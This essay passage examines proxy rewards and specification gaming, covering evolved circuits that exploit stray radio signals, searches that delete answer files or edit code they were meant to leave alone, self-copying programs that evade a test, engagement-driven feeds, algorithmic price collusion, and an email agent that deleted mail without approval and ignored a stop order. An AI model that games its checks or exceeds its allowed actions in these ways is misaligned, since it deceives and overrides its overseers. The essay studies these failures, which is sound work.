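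Even so, 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, smaller than many phone photos. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by assuming much larger quantities. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a plan for every contingency might have to list millions or billions of outcomes.

The first of those estimates is questionable. D measures only the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, whereas a complete record of everything a coding agent will see might fill terabytes. D is far smaller than that if many records are equally safe, for example because they differ only in the second at which a customer logged in. It approaches the length of a full record only if very few of the possible records are acceptable. The factor 1/p could still make the total enormous, since an agent has little chance of producing any one exact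 record.

### Are rewards really independent?

Theorem 1 assumes that knowing the reward of one outcome does not help predict the reward of any other. Under this assumption, learning that a blackout on Monday is bad would give no reason to think that a blackout on Tuesday is bad. People's preferences are much more regular than this, and designers rely on that regularity whenever they write a rule.

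Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and the agent knows which outcomes belong together, but rewards are still independent across groups. The bound has the same form, except that p becomes the attainability of the most attainable group. A group counts as attained if any outcome in it occurs.

Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping similar outcomes may not help much. If similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, a group is no easier to reach than any one of its members, and the minimum stays at 2.3 million bits. If instead a group contains a million outcomes, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the chance that at least one is attainable is about 63 per cent, and the minimum falls to about 3.7 bits.

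Real environments are probably somewhere between these extremes. An operator cannot choose the exact hourly demand for electricity, but can usually keep the lights on whatever the demand is. The group of records in which the lights stay on is therefore highly attainable, even though no single record in it is.

But that group would not be safe. In Marklund and colleagues' example, an agent reduces the number of outages by loosening the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator that is supposed to test its code. The lights stay on until a much larger blackout occurs. A safe group would have to exclude this and every other dangerous way of keeping the lights on, and there may be too many to identify in advance.

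How hard this is depends on how well an agent can generalise from one group to another, and Theorem 2 assumes that it can't. In practice, an agent that learns that people object to being electrocuted has learned something about an enormous range of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalisation to later work. Until somebody extends the theorem to cover them, the figure of 2.3 million bits illustrates how quickly the problem could grow, but it is not an estimate for any real agent.

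The theorem also covers only rewards that depend entirely on outcomes and are fixed in advance by the designer, so it does not apply to a system that copies human actions or one whose designer keeps correcting the proxy. The theorem does not show that a trained model will pursue its training reward this single-mindedly once it is in use. Marklund and colleagues identify whether it will as a question for further research.

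### Why a little optimisation can still help

A proxy that is dangerous to maximize may still be useful if the agent follows it only loosely. Marklund and colleagues prove this in Theorem 3, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". They start with the policies that look best before anyone knows anything about the environment or the true reward, and give each an equal probability. The agent may then change these probabilities to maximize

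λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from the original probabilities)

where λ is the optimisation pressure. (It is unrelated to the λ in the spam score.) When λ is zero, the agent keeps the original probabilities and achieves V₀. As λ increases, it favours policies with higher proxy scores more strongly.

If there is some chance that the starting policies differ in true value, the theorem guarantees that some proxy and some positive λ will give an expected result above V₀. This holds however little information the designer can convey through the proxy.

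Suppose one policy is worth 0.6 and another 0.4, but the designer does not know which is which. Choosing at random gives 0.5 on average. Now suppose a weak proxy identifies the better policy 60 per cent of the time, and the agent chooses the policy the proxy favours with a probability of 60 per cent. The agent then chooses the better policy 52 per cent of the time, and the average rises to 0.504. The gain is small because the proxy is not very accurate and the agent only slightly favours the policy it picks out.

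With only these two policies, following the proxy completely would do better still, averaging 0.52. Limiting the pressure matters when there are so many policies that a thorough search is likely to find one whose proxy score is far too high.

In the theorem's proof, the proxy is a scaled-down copy of the true reward with independent random noise added, so its errors do not favour bad outcomes. A designer's actual proxy could be consistently wrong in one direction, like a counter that favours misleading advertisements, and even slight optimisation pressure might then do harm. The theorem also does not specify how much pressure is too much. Gao and colleagues could see where their language models began to get worse because they had a gold score for every answer. Most owners use a proxy because they have no such score, so they may not notice when further optimisation starts to make outcomes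 worse.

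## Can a search use things its designers left out?

Most theorems about proxies take the set of available options as given. So does Broersen's objection to the chess robot, that a program cannot leave the search space its programmers defined. In practice, a designer lists the candidates a search may try but can be wrong about what each one will do. Some of the clearest evidence comes from researchers who evolved electronic circuits, scored them on real hardware and examined how the winners worked.

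### The evolved radio

An oscillator is a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady frequency. Engineers usually set the frequency with a resistor and a capacitor, but large capacitors are difficult to build into a chip. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), Bird and Layzell describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator from ten transistors and no capacitors.

Layzell plugged the transistors into a board of electronic switches. The board had about 1,500 switches, according to *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003). A computer could open or close each one, connecting the transistors in an enormous number of ways. It built each candidate circuit on the board, waited 5 milliseconds for it to settle, and measured its output for 2 milliseconds. It then produced the next generation by combining the switch settings of the better-scoring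 candidates and making random changes.

The target frequency was 25 kHz (25,000 cycles per second). For any output above 60 Hz, the score was

score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the average amplitude, or strength, of the output, f is its average frequency, and k is a constant. The last bracket is largest when f equals the target. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency, f_min/f_max, rewards a steady output. At 60 Hz or below, the score was just a, because the British mains supply hums at 50 Hz and Layzell did not want to mistake the hum for oscillation.

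The first term rewarded any strong output, even noise. Layzell found this necessary after preliminary experiments that rewarded only oscillation. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so the search had very little to build on in those experiments.

Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target frequency, with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Even these circuits were hard to explain. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. Simulated copies did not oscillate, although the simulation included the stray capacitance that the researchers expected in the real board.

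Some other circuits scored well without being oscillators. On an oscilloscope, their output was a 10 to 50 millivolt signal with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. They seemed to be amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals were stable enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The printed tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. They led to an open switch whose high resistance let the circuit respond to very faint signals. In many of the non-oscillating circuits, the output voltage rose when somebody brought a hand close.

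The radio resulted from a misspecified score and a source of input that the designers had not modelled. The score rewarded amplitude, which favoured amplifiers, and an amplifier could then also earn points for frequency by picking up signals in the room. Layzell had excluded one outside signal, the mains hum, because he knew about it.

### An oscilloscope, a soldering iron and five unconnected cells

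Other circuits depended on equipment that happened to be in the laboratory. In earlier experiments, Layzell found circuits that worked only while the oscilloscope he used to observe them was plugged in, because it gave current a path to the 0-volt line. When he simulated one of these circuits with a resistance in place of the oscilloscope, the circuit worked.

Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering. Such a circuit would work again, whether the iron was on or off, only if the computer set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suggest that this order left behind some initial condition, such as an electric charge, that the circuit needed. A complete description of the design would therefore have had to include the order.

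Thompson (1996) had already reported a similar surprise in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*. His circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using only a 100-cell corner of a reconfigurable chip. It had no clock, and each cell responded in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones it had to time. Many people thought the task was impossible. Over two to three weeks, the search tested 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations and produced a circuit that appeared to work perfectly.

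Thompson tested which cells the circuit needed by holding them at constant values and checking whether it performed worse. It needed only 32 of the 100, including a few with no wired path to the output. Thompson suggested that these few influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

This circuit was less fragile than some later accounts suggest. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) says that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory, but Thompson found that it worked perfectly across the 10-degree range that occurred during the search, and made only brief errors when he warmed the chip with a light bulb. When he moved the circuit to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of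 a perfect score in that region.

Still, a circuit that uses an unmodelled channel usually depends on it. The evolved radio would be useless in a room without computers. This kind of scope creep differs from a steady gain in abilities, because moving the system somewhere else may be enough to break it.

### The search space as described and the machine as built

In one sense, all of these searches stayed within their search spaces. Thompson encoded each candidate as a string of 1,800 bits, which gives 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible circuits, and the search never tried anything else. The evolved radio was likewise a permitted pattern of open and closed switches. But the researchers had not described everything those patterns would do on a real board in a real room.

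A designer who defines a search space provides a list of candidates and usually has a theory of how they behave. The search scores each candidate by running it, so the scores don't depend on the theory. Broersen is right that a program can choose only from the options its programmers provide, but those options can have effects the programmers didn't anticipate.

Bird and Layzell argue that anything like the radio is practically impossible to evolve in a simulation. An experimenter simulating a circuit must write rules for how each outside influence affects each part and, to keep the calculation manageable, must leave out whatever seems irrelevant. If nobody writes a rule for radio waves, no simulated circuit can receive them. Physical hardware is exposed to these signals whether or not anyone has thought of them. Bird and colleagues compare the parts and signals available to a search to the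 letters of an alphabet. A simulated search can combine the letters into new words, while a physical one can also add letters.

Bird and Layzell consider three properties necessary: the parts must be physical, have no fixed roles, and be sensitive to many kinds of influence. Engineers normally prevent the last two. Thompson explains that designers of digital circuits avoid many possible connections so that they can treat the transistors as simple logic gates. He deliberately lifted these restrictions. An ordinary chess program runs on hardware designed with them in place, so it is very unlikely to become a radio.

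### Gaps in software

Even on a chip that works as designed, a program can have effects its programmers did not anticipate, because it shares memory, files and other people's code with the rest of the computer. Lehman and colleagues collected cases by asking for anecdotes on the mailing lists of researchers who use evolution in computers. They received 90 submissions and published 32, listing the contributors as co-authors. They chose the 32 as a "greatest hits" collection, so the cases show what can happen but not how often it does.

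"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" sorts its anecdotes into four categories, one of which, "unintended debugging", covers cases in which a search exploited a bug that the researchers had not known about. In one case, from 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs for a tournament of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could express its moves as very large coordinates. It won many games by opening with a move extremely far away, because the opposing programs enlarged their stored board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. A program that stored one byte per square would need a terabyte for a board a million squares wide and a million high.

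This is about the closest case in the evidence to Broersen's chess program. The rules allowed the distant move, and the network only chose moves. But the move won because of its effect on the opponent's computer, which was not part of the game. It also exploited a choice the other programmers had made, since a program that recorded only the occupied squares would have been safe.

In the same year, Robert Feldt used a simulation to evolve software for stopping aircraft landing on a carrier. The software controlled the pressure on a braking cable, and the score penalised stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing.

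Feldt's case qualifies Bird and Layzell's contrast between simulation and hardware. His simulator could contain only influences that someone had programmed, but someone had programmed the overflow without realising it. An experimenter who writes a simulation's code determines every interaction that is possible in it, but may not know them all.

Lehman and colleagues also describe a program-repair experiment in which the evaluator compared each candidate program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files when it ran, and the evaluator then gave every candidate a perfect score. Lehman and colleagues class this as a misspecified score, but the deletion also required an unmodelled channel, the program's access to the answer files.

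### Searches in which a language model writes the changes

In many recent searches, a language model proposes changes to each program, replacing random mutation. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used such a system, AlphaEvolve, on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on several. They also observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited weaknesses in the code that checked its answers. For example, a checker might test whether a function is positive only at selected points, so a function that is negative between them would pass. In such cases the program does only what its designers expect and the check is too weak, so the search is not using an unmodelled channel.

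In *Vulcan* (2025), a language model wrote programs to decide what a computer should keep in its cache, a small store of data for quick access. The evaluator relied on each program's own figure for the extra memory it used, and these figures were consistently too low. The under-reporting accounted for part of the programs' measured improvement of 3 to 5.1 per cent over a simple baseline.

The clearest recent example is in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026). When a language model reads a long text, it stores intermediate results that take up a lot of memory. The researchers searched for a program that could discard most of these results without making the model's answers much worse. Two early runs produced programs that scored 95.6, the same as keeping everything, because they discarded nothing. A missing five-character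 fragment of code made them return the full list of items instead of the short list to keep, and the evaluator did not check the list's length. After the researchers restored the fragment, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0 with 88 per cent of the stored results discarded.

In a later run, the same fault appeared in code that the search was not supposed to change. Markers in the file showed which part the search was allowed to edit, and the code that selected the items was outside them. But the software that applied the edits did not enforce the markers, and its standard instructions to the language model did not mention them. Poudel and colleagues describe the limit as "documentary, not enforced". The altered program scored about 5 points more than the best legitimate program, and the search then discarded the legitimate one. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding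 Agents* (2026) explains that a candidate with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents, so that later generations inherit the fault.

Unlike the evolved circuits, which were all on their designers' list of candidates however strangely they behaved, the altered program in this run was not on its designers' list. The search therefore left the search space as the designers had described it. The software's limit was wider than the one they believed they had set.

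### How far trial and error went

People often describe these cases as though the machines had intentions. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) says the evolved radio "cheated". Jason Lohn, who led a group at NASA working on evolved hardware, told Salon about experiments in which researchers had accidentally powered their circuits through a faulty wire. Lohn joked that evolution "doesn't want to see that wire fixed", because repairing it often ruined the most promising circuits.

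The circuits did nothing to keep the wire faulty, and the oscillators did nothing to stop anyone from unplugging the soldering iron. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, these circuits had no model of the future and no means of acting on one. The search that produced them could not look ahead either, so it could exploit a channel only if that channel affected a score during testing.

Lehman and colleagues also report the case that most resembles a plan, an experiment by Charles Ofria. Ofria was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system tested it separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The rate of copying stayed level for a while and then rose again. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs did not copy themselves when they received those inputs. In the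 main population, where the inputs varied, they copied themselves quickly.

Ofria made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones, but this only partly solved the problem. Some programs now randomised whether they performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and an even chance of copying itself faster afterwards. Lehman and colleagues compare the original behaviour to "playing dead", but it required no awareness of being tested, because the system deleted the mutants that copied quickly during testing and left the rest. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and deleting any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

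Searches that use language models are harder to judge, because a language model can sometimes predict what an edit will do. But the model in Poudel and colleagues' experiment was fairly small and ran without step-by-step reasoning, and it could easily have left out the five missing characters by accident. The search would have kept the edit either way. Agents that plan their own actions need separate tests.

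An ordinary chess engine has much less opportunity than any of these systems to use things its designers left out, because it compares moves using only its model of the board. The noughts-and-crosses network learned to crash its opponents because its score came from real games, including those in which the opponent crashed. Training a chess program on games against other programs could reward the same behaviour if some legal sequence of moves happened to crash an opponent, but the program would have to find that sequence on a board with only 64 squares.

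## Do deployed systems change the people and markets they measure?

Readers, customers and competitors respond to what a deployed system does. A recommender, for example, chooses which posts or videos each user sees, and its developers train it further on records of what people click. If last month's posts changed what people click on this month, the recommender has helped to produce the data it learns from. A narrow system could therefore have large effects outside its task without planning them, or even having a model of the people it affects.

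### How a system can change its own data

People respond to what the system does, their responses become its data, and training then favours whatever raised the score. This loop is not always harmful. A good collision alarm makes drivers brake, so the crashes it predicts do not happen. But suppose a program rates pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because they did well in the past, when doctors treated them aggressively. If a hospital then treats them less aggressively, more of them may get worse.

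*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies cases in which a program's behaviour changes the inputs it receives. One example is a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its audience easier to predict. It can do the latter without persuading anyone. If it recommends inflammatory articles and users with moderate views leave, the remaining users may be more predictable and its accuracy may rise.

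Whether training favours such behaviour depends on which results it gives credit for. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when a behaviour would raise the score but the learner acts as if it would not, for example because its training counts only the current click. They use a very small example to show that developers can reveal a hidden incentive without changing the scoring. In it, a program repeatedly chooses to "defect" or "cooperate", terms from the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Its score in each round depends on its current choice and its previous one.

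| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and costs a full point in the next round. A program that has just defected will score −5 over the next ten rounds if it keeps defecting, but −1 if it switches to cooperating. Cooperating is like showing users a less popular video today because it will make them easier to predict tomorrow. Krueger and colleagues wanted a program that would ignore the later gain from cooperating, so they gave it credit only for the current round. With an ordinary training method, it learned to defect, as they intended.

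They then added population-based training, which trains many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. A program that happened to cooperate in one round scored higher in the next, so the method was more likely to copy it. In large groups, cooperation often spread, although nobody had changed the scoring rule and no program looked ahead.

Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, failed the test in three of five runs without any copying. It usually repeated its last choice, so it mostly recorded defecting after defecting, which scores −0.5, and cooperating after cooperating, which scores 0. As a result, cooperating no longer looked worse than defecting.

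Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users became more interested in any topic it put at the top, and used the service more or less often depending on how much they liked what they saw. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders more than 60 per cent accurate. Moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier choices, largely solved the problem in the small tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

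The simulation shows that changing how a recommender is trained can make it alter its audience more. The researchers chose in advance how easily the simulated people change, so the simulation can't measure how easily real people do.

### Russell's claim about clicks

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, believes that deployed systems are already changing the people they measure. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that social-media algorithms built to maximize clicks will "learn to manipulate humans to make them more predictable". In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argues that the way to maximize clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, he writes, so the algorithm pushes users towards extremes.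 In the essay he says that this may be contributing to polarization, while in the book he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

In principle, a recommender can get more clicks if a reader's interests become easier to predict. A reader who is equally likely to want politics or sport, and gives no sign of which, will click on about half of what the recommender offers. If that reader came to want only politics, the recommender could get a click every time.

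But changing people is hard. The forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, which quotes the passage from Russell's book, accepts that a sophisticated enough system would do what he describes but doubts that current ones do. It suggests that any gain from changing users would be indistinguishable from noise and tiny compared with the gain from showing them what they already want. It also separates changing what people want from telling them about something new. A user who discovers a gardening channel and clicks on dozens of its videos may have liked gardening all along.

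The training method also matters. Rewarding a recommender only for the current click does not encourage it to change users so that they click more later, unless something else in its training reveals that incentive. According to the same discussion, Facebook has experimented with reinforcement learning for its notifications, using a method that can give credit for later results. Russell's mechanism is therefore possible there, but the use of this method is not evidence that it learned to change anyone's preferences.

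YouTube was once the standard example. Quanta Magazine called it the most alarming case of misaligned AI and reported one researcher's experience that videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. Later studies found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. *Book Review*, a review of *Human Compatible* on the blog Slate Star Codex, cites research finding that YouTube's recommendations did not tend to radicalize viewers. It adds that some people thought the older algorithms, which the research did not cover, were much worse. The wider evidence on such "rabbit holes" is mixed, partly because almost every paper defines them differently (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023, *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*).

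### What engagement ranking selects

The evidence about Twitter, now called X, is better. In 2023 its ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for two minutes. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all of these in random order.

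The tweets selected by the ranking expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more political hostility (by 0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (by 0.17). Overall, users said they wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more than the recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but wanted the ranked political tweets less (by 0.18).

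For political tweets, engagement was a poor proxy for what users said they wanted. It may have been a better proxy for Twitter's goals, since the company had found in randomized tests that its engagement-based ranking kept people on the platform longer.

Asking users what they want to see would not remove the problem entirely. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by users' stated preferences, the selection became less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. They had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a larger pool might have contained more civil tweets from the other side.

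The audit is strong evidence of what the ranking selected in those two weeks, but much weaker evidence that the ranking changed anybody, because readers reported how they felt immediately after each tweet and the feeling may not have lasted. To find out whether a feed changes people, researchers have to alter it and observe the effects.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarization.

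Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suggest why in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed, so the experiment could test the effect of switching ranking on as well as off.

Switching the ranked feed off had no significant effect on political attitudes, as in the Meta study. Switching it on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, users who switched to the ranked feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological one to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party allegiance and their feelings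 towards the two parties did not change.

The ranking had also led them to follow more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that the chronological feeds of users who had switched contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of users who had not. Users who switch the ranking off keep seeing posts from accounts they chose to follow after the ranking showed them, which helps to explain why switching it off does so little.

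This is a feedback loop, but it differs somewhat from the one Russell describes. Following an account changes what a person sees, which can change their opinions without changing their underlying preferences. The experiment did not measure whether users became more predictable, or show that the ranking favoured conservative posts because those posts made users click more later. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, although an earlier study found a similar tilt when Twitter introduced its ranking in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not observe.

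*Reranking partisan animosity* (Piccardi et al., 2024) reports a ten-day experiment that reranked the feeds of 1,256 X users to show either more or fewer posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes. Users who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, and users who saw more felt colder. Rates of reposting and liking did not change significantly.

The largest of these experiments ran for six months around the 2024 US election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings, which promoted material such as constructive comments, reliable news and posts that appeal to both parties. Together, the alternatives reduced an index of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party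 and the other party fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, which would undo roughly two and a half years of the gap's long-term growth in the United States.

That effect is small, and the experiment found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. Users also reported slightly worse experiences. However, the researchers could alter only desktop feeds, while most people use social media on their phones, and they could not test how writers would respond if a whole platform changed its ranking.

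If a platform's ranking already maximised the time people spent on the site, any change to it should reduce that time. The alternative rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. X may have been optimising for something other than time, but its ranking was clearly not maximising time. This makes it less likely, though not impossible, that X's ranking had learned to change users' preferences to get more clicks later.

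### Prices that rise without an agreement

Recommenders can change markets too. As *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) explains, some studies find that recommendations lead each person to explore more widely while concentrating total demand on fewer products. Others find that recommendations narrow individual choices as well. Pricing programs affect markets more directly, and another program may respond to the prices they set.

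In 2020, Calvano and colleagues simulated two firms selling competing products, each using a Q-learning program to set its price. Each program took recent prices as input, tried different prices and learned which earned the most profit. Nobody instructed the programs to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices. They still settled on prices above the competitive level, the level reached when each firm charges its most profitable price given the other's price.

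When one program undercut the other, the other lowered its price too, and prices later recovered. Calvano and colleagues took this as evidence that the programs had learned to deter undercutting by punishing it, as a cartel does. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment and found the same high prices and the same pattern. They then stopped the programs from learning and tested the punishment separately. It deterred only a price cut that no profit-maximizing firm would choose. They conclude that high prices survive "because deviation is never tried, not because it would not pay".

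Programs can also reach high prices through a statistical mistake. Suppose two petrol stations can each charge a high or a low price. Each earns 10 if both charge the high price and 6 if both charge the low price. If their prices differ, the cheaper station earns 12 and the more expensive one earns 3. A station therefore earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does.

If the two programs learn at a similar pace, so that their prices match 90 per cent of the time, the high price earns an average of 9.3 in each program's records and the low price 6.6. The high price therefore wrongly looks better. Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning program made a similar mistake when it kept repeating its own last choice. A program that also had data on what the other price would have earned would favour the low price, which earns 12 rather than 10 when the rival's price is high and 6 rather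 than 3 when it is low. In simulations described in *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), programs with this full feedback reached competitive prices, while those that received only the results of their own choices ended up with higher ones.

Firms can also arrive at high prices without Q-learning. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) identifies conditions under which this happens when firms estimate demand without accounting for their competitors' prices. (Here, "misspecified" refers to the demand model, not the proxy.) The firms don't need to use identical programs in step with each other.

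Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that their simulated programs learned slowly, and attributed this to the method, Q-learning. The programs needed about a million rounds to settle, which would take 114 years in the German petrol market, where prices change about once an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) explains that Q-learning is slow because it has to estimate the value of every possible price after every combination of recent prices. A program also cannot learn to collude while its rival is still choosing prices at random, because a random rival does not punish undercutting.

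A firm could first train its program in a simulated market, but the result would depend on how closely the simulation resembled its competitors. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reviews studies in which collusion proved fragile, and analyses firms' choice of algorithm as a decision their designers could make together. Collusion is generally harder to sustain with more than two firms, but most of the research is on pairs.

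The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Assad and colleagues, who studied German petrol stations as pricing software spread among them. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both adopted the software but not when only one did, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). We would expect this if margins rose because the programs responded to each other. If the software had simply helped each station judge demand better, a single adopter should have benefited too.

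The increase was gradual and took a couple of years, which suggests learning. At one price change an hour, two years allows only about 17,500 changes, too few for the stations' software to have learned in the same way as the programs in the 2020 simulation. People who collude over petrol prices have taken a similar length of time, so the timing does not show whether the programs found the higher prices themselves or managers gradually adjusted their settings. The stations chose whether to adopt the software, so this was not a randomized experiment.

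Prices can also rise for everyone when some sellers adopt faster pricing technology than their rivals, according to research cited in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. The paper also cites a study of Amazon that found repricing patterns consistent with tacit collusion, meaning collusion without an explicit agreement. Many countries prohibit only explicit agreements on prices, according to *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026), so programs that reach the same prices by responding to each other may not break the law.

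### Is this outside the system's scope?

A recommender that changes people's opinions is still only choosing and ordering posts. If its owner did not intend the change, the change is a side effect of a permitted action, like the extra work a mail filter creates for senders when it returns their messages. The experiments on X show that a feed can have such effects, though mostly small ones.

Russell goes further, claiming that training favours certain posts because they make users easier to predict. If so, the system can improve its score by changing its users, which the designers did not model. For deployed recommenders, this is still an inference. Researchers could test it by training one recommender on immediate clicks and another on clicks over several months, then comparing how predictable their users become. None of the experiments on real platforms made this comparison.

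Simulations show that pricing programs can learn to charge high prices without an agreement, and the German petrol study is good evidence that margins rise when both competitors use pricing software. The claim that the petrol programs learned to keep prices high by themselves is again an inference.

It is also less clear that the pricing programs exceeded their scope. The health-care algorithm failed by its owners' standard because it overlooked sick patients they wanted to find, whereas petrol stations that bought pricing software wanted higher profits and got them. Drivers pay the same for petrol whatever the owner intended, but the owner's intent determines whether the higher prices are within the software's scope. They are outside it if the owner would have refused to join a cartel, and within it if the owner expected competitors' programs to respond in this way and welcomed it.

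## What happens when a general-purpose agent is given a narrow task

A petrol station's pricing program can only set prices. Firms now also give narrow jobs to general-purpose agents, which can plan and use tools across many tasks. Even when the job is as narrow as before, these agents can act far outside it.

Suppose the owner of an inbox asks an agent to deal with junk mail. A spam filter could only deliver or block each message, but the agent may also be able to write to senders, change the account's settings and permanently delete old mail. It runs on a language model trained on a vast amount of text, so it can represent the senders, the owner and the firm that runs the mail service, none of which appears in a filter's model. Unlike the filter, the agent may therefore be able to find and take actions that could do harm outside the inbox, even though both have the same goal.

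Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had a mild version of this problem in February 2026. She connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the same procedure had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On her much bigger real inbox, the agent started deleting messages. It kept going after she told it to stop, so she had to run to the computer it was using. The agent had to condense all that mail to fit its working memory, and it seems to have dropped the instruction to wait. A spam filter can't fail this way because its limits are built into the program.

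### Why firms use agents for narrow jobs

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in May 2012 that even a very capable AI need not act at all. He was criticizing the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of AI, and *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument. His main example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to follow, replace or ignore. Karnofsky calls such a program a tool, and uses "agent" for a program that carries out the best-scoring action itself. In most software, programmers can separate the calculation from the action, so he expected they could build general AI as a tool too.

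He also objected that Omohundro had assumed the point in dispute by defining an AI as something that acts in the world. This is a fair objection to the claim that every powerful AI will have the drives Omohundro describes, but it does not apply to systems that people have deliberately built to act.

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs will lose out to agent AIs, partly because tools have to wait for people, who are slow. If a person's approval takes half the time of each financial trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of trading. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, the person at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

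Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from and how long to work on a problem. An agent can always restrict itself to giving answers, so once it has learned when not to act, it should perform at least as well as a tool. This follows if performance means the agent's score, since having more actions available can never lower the best score it can reach. But some of those actions may harm whatever the score leaves out.

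Karnofsky was partly right about how AI would develop. Spreadsheets still do nothing until someone uses them, and early language models did a wide range of work just by answering questions. But AI companies then set out to build agents because their customers wanted them, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The supplement also argues that engineers cannot keep an AI a docile tool just by wanting it to be one, because training an AI to be effective tends to make it behave more like an agent.

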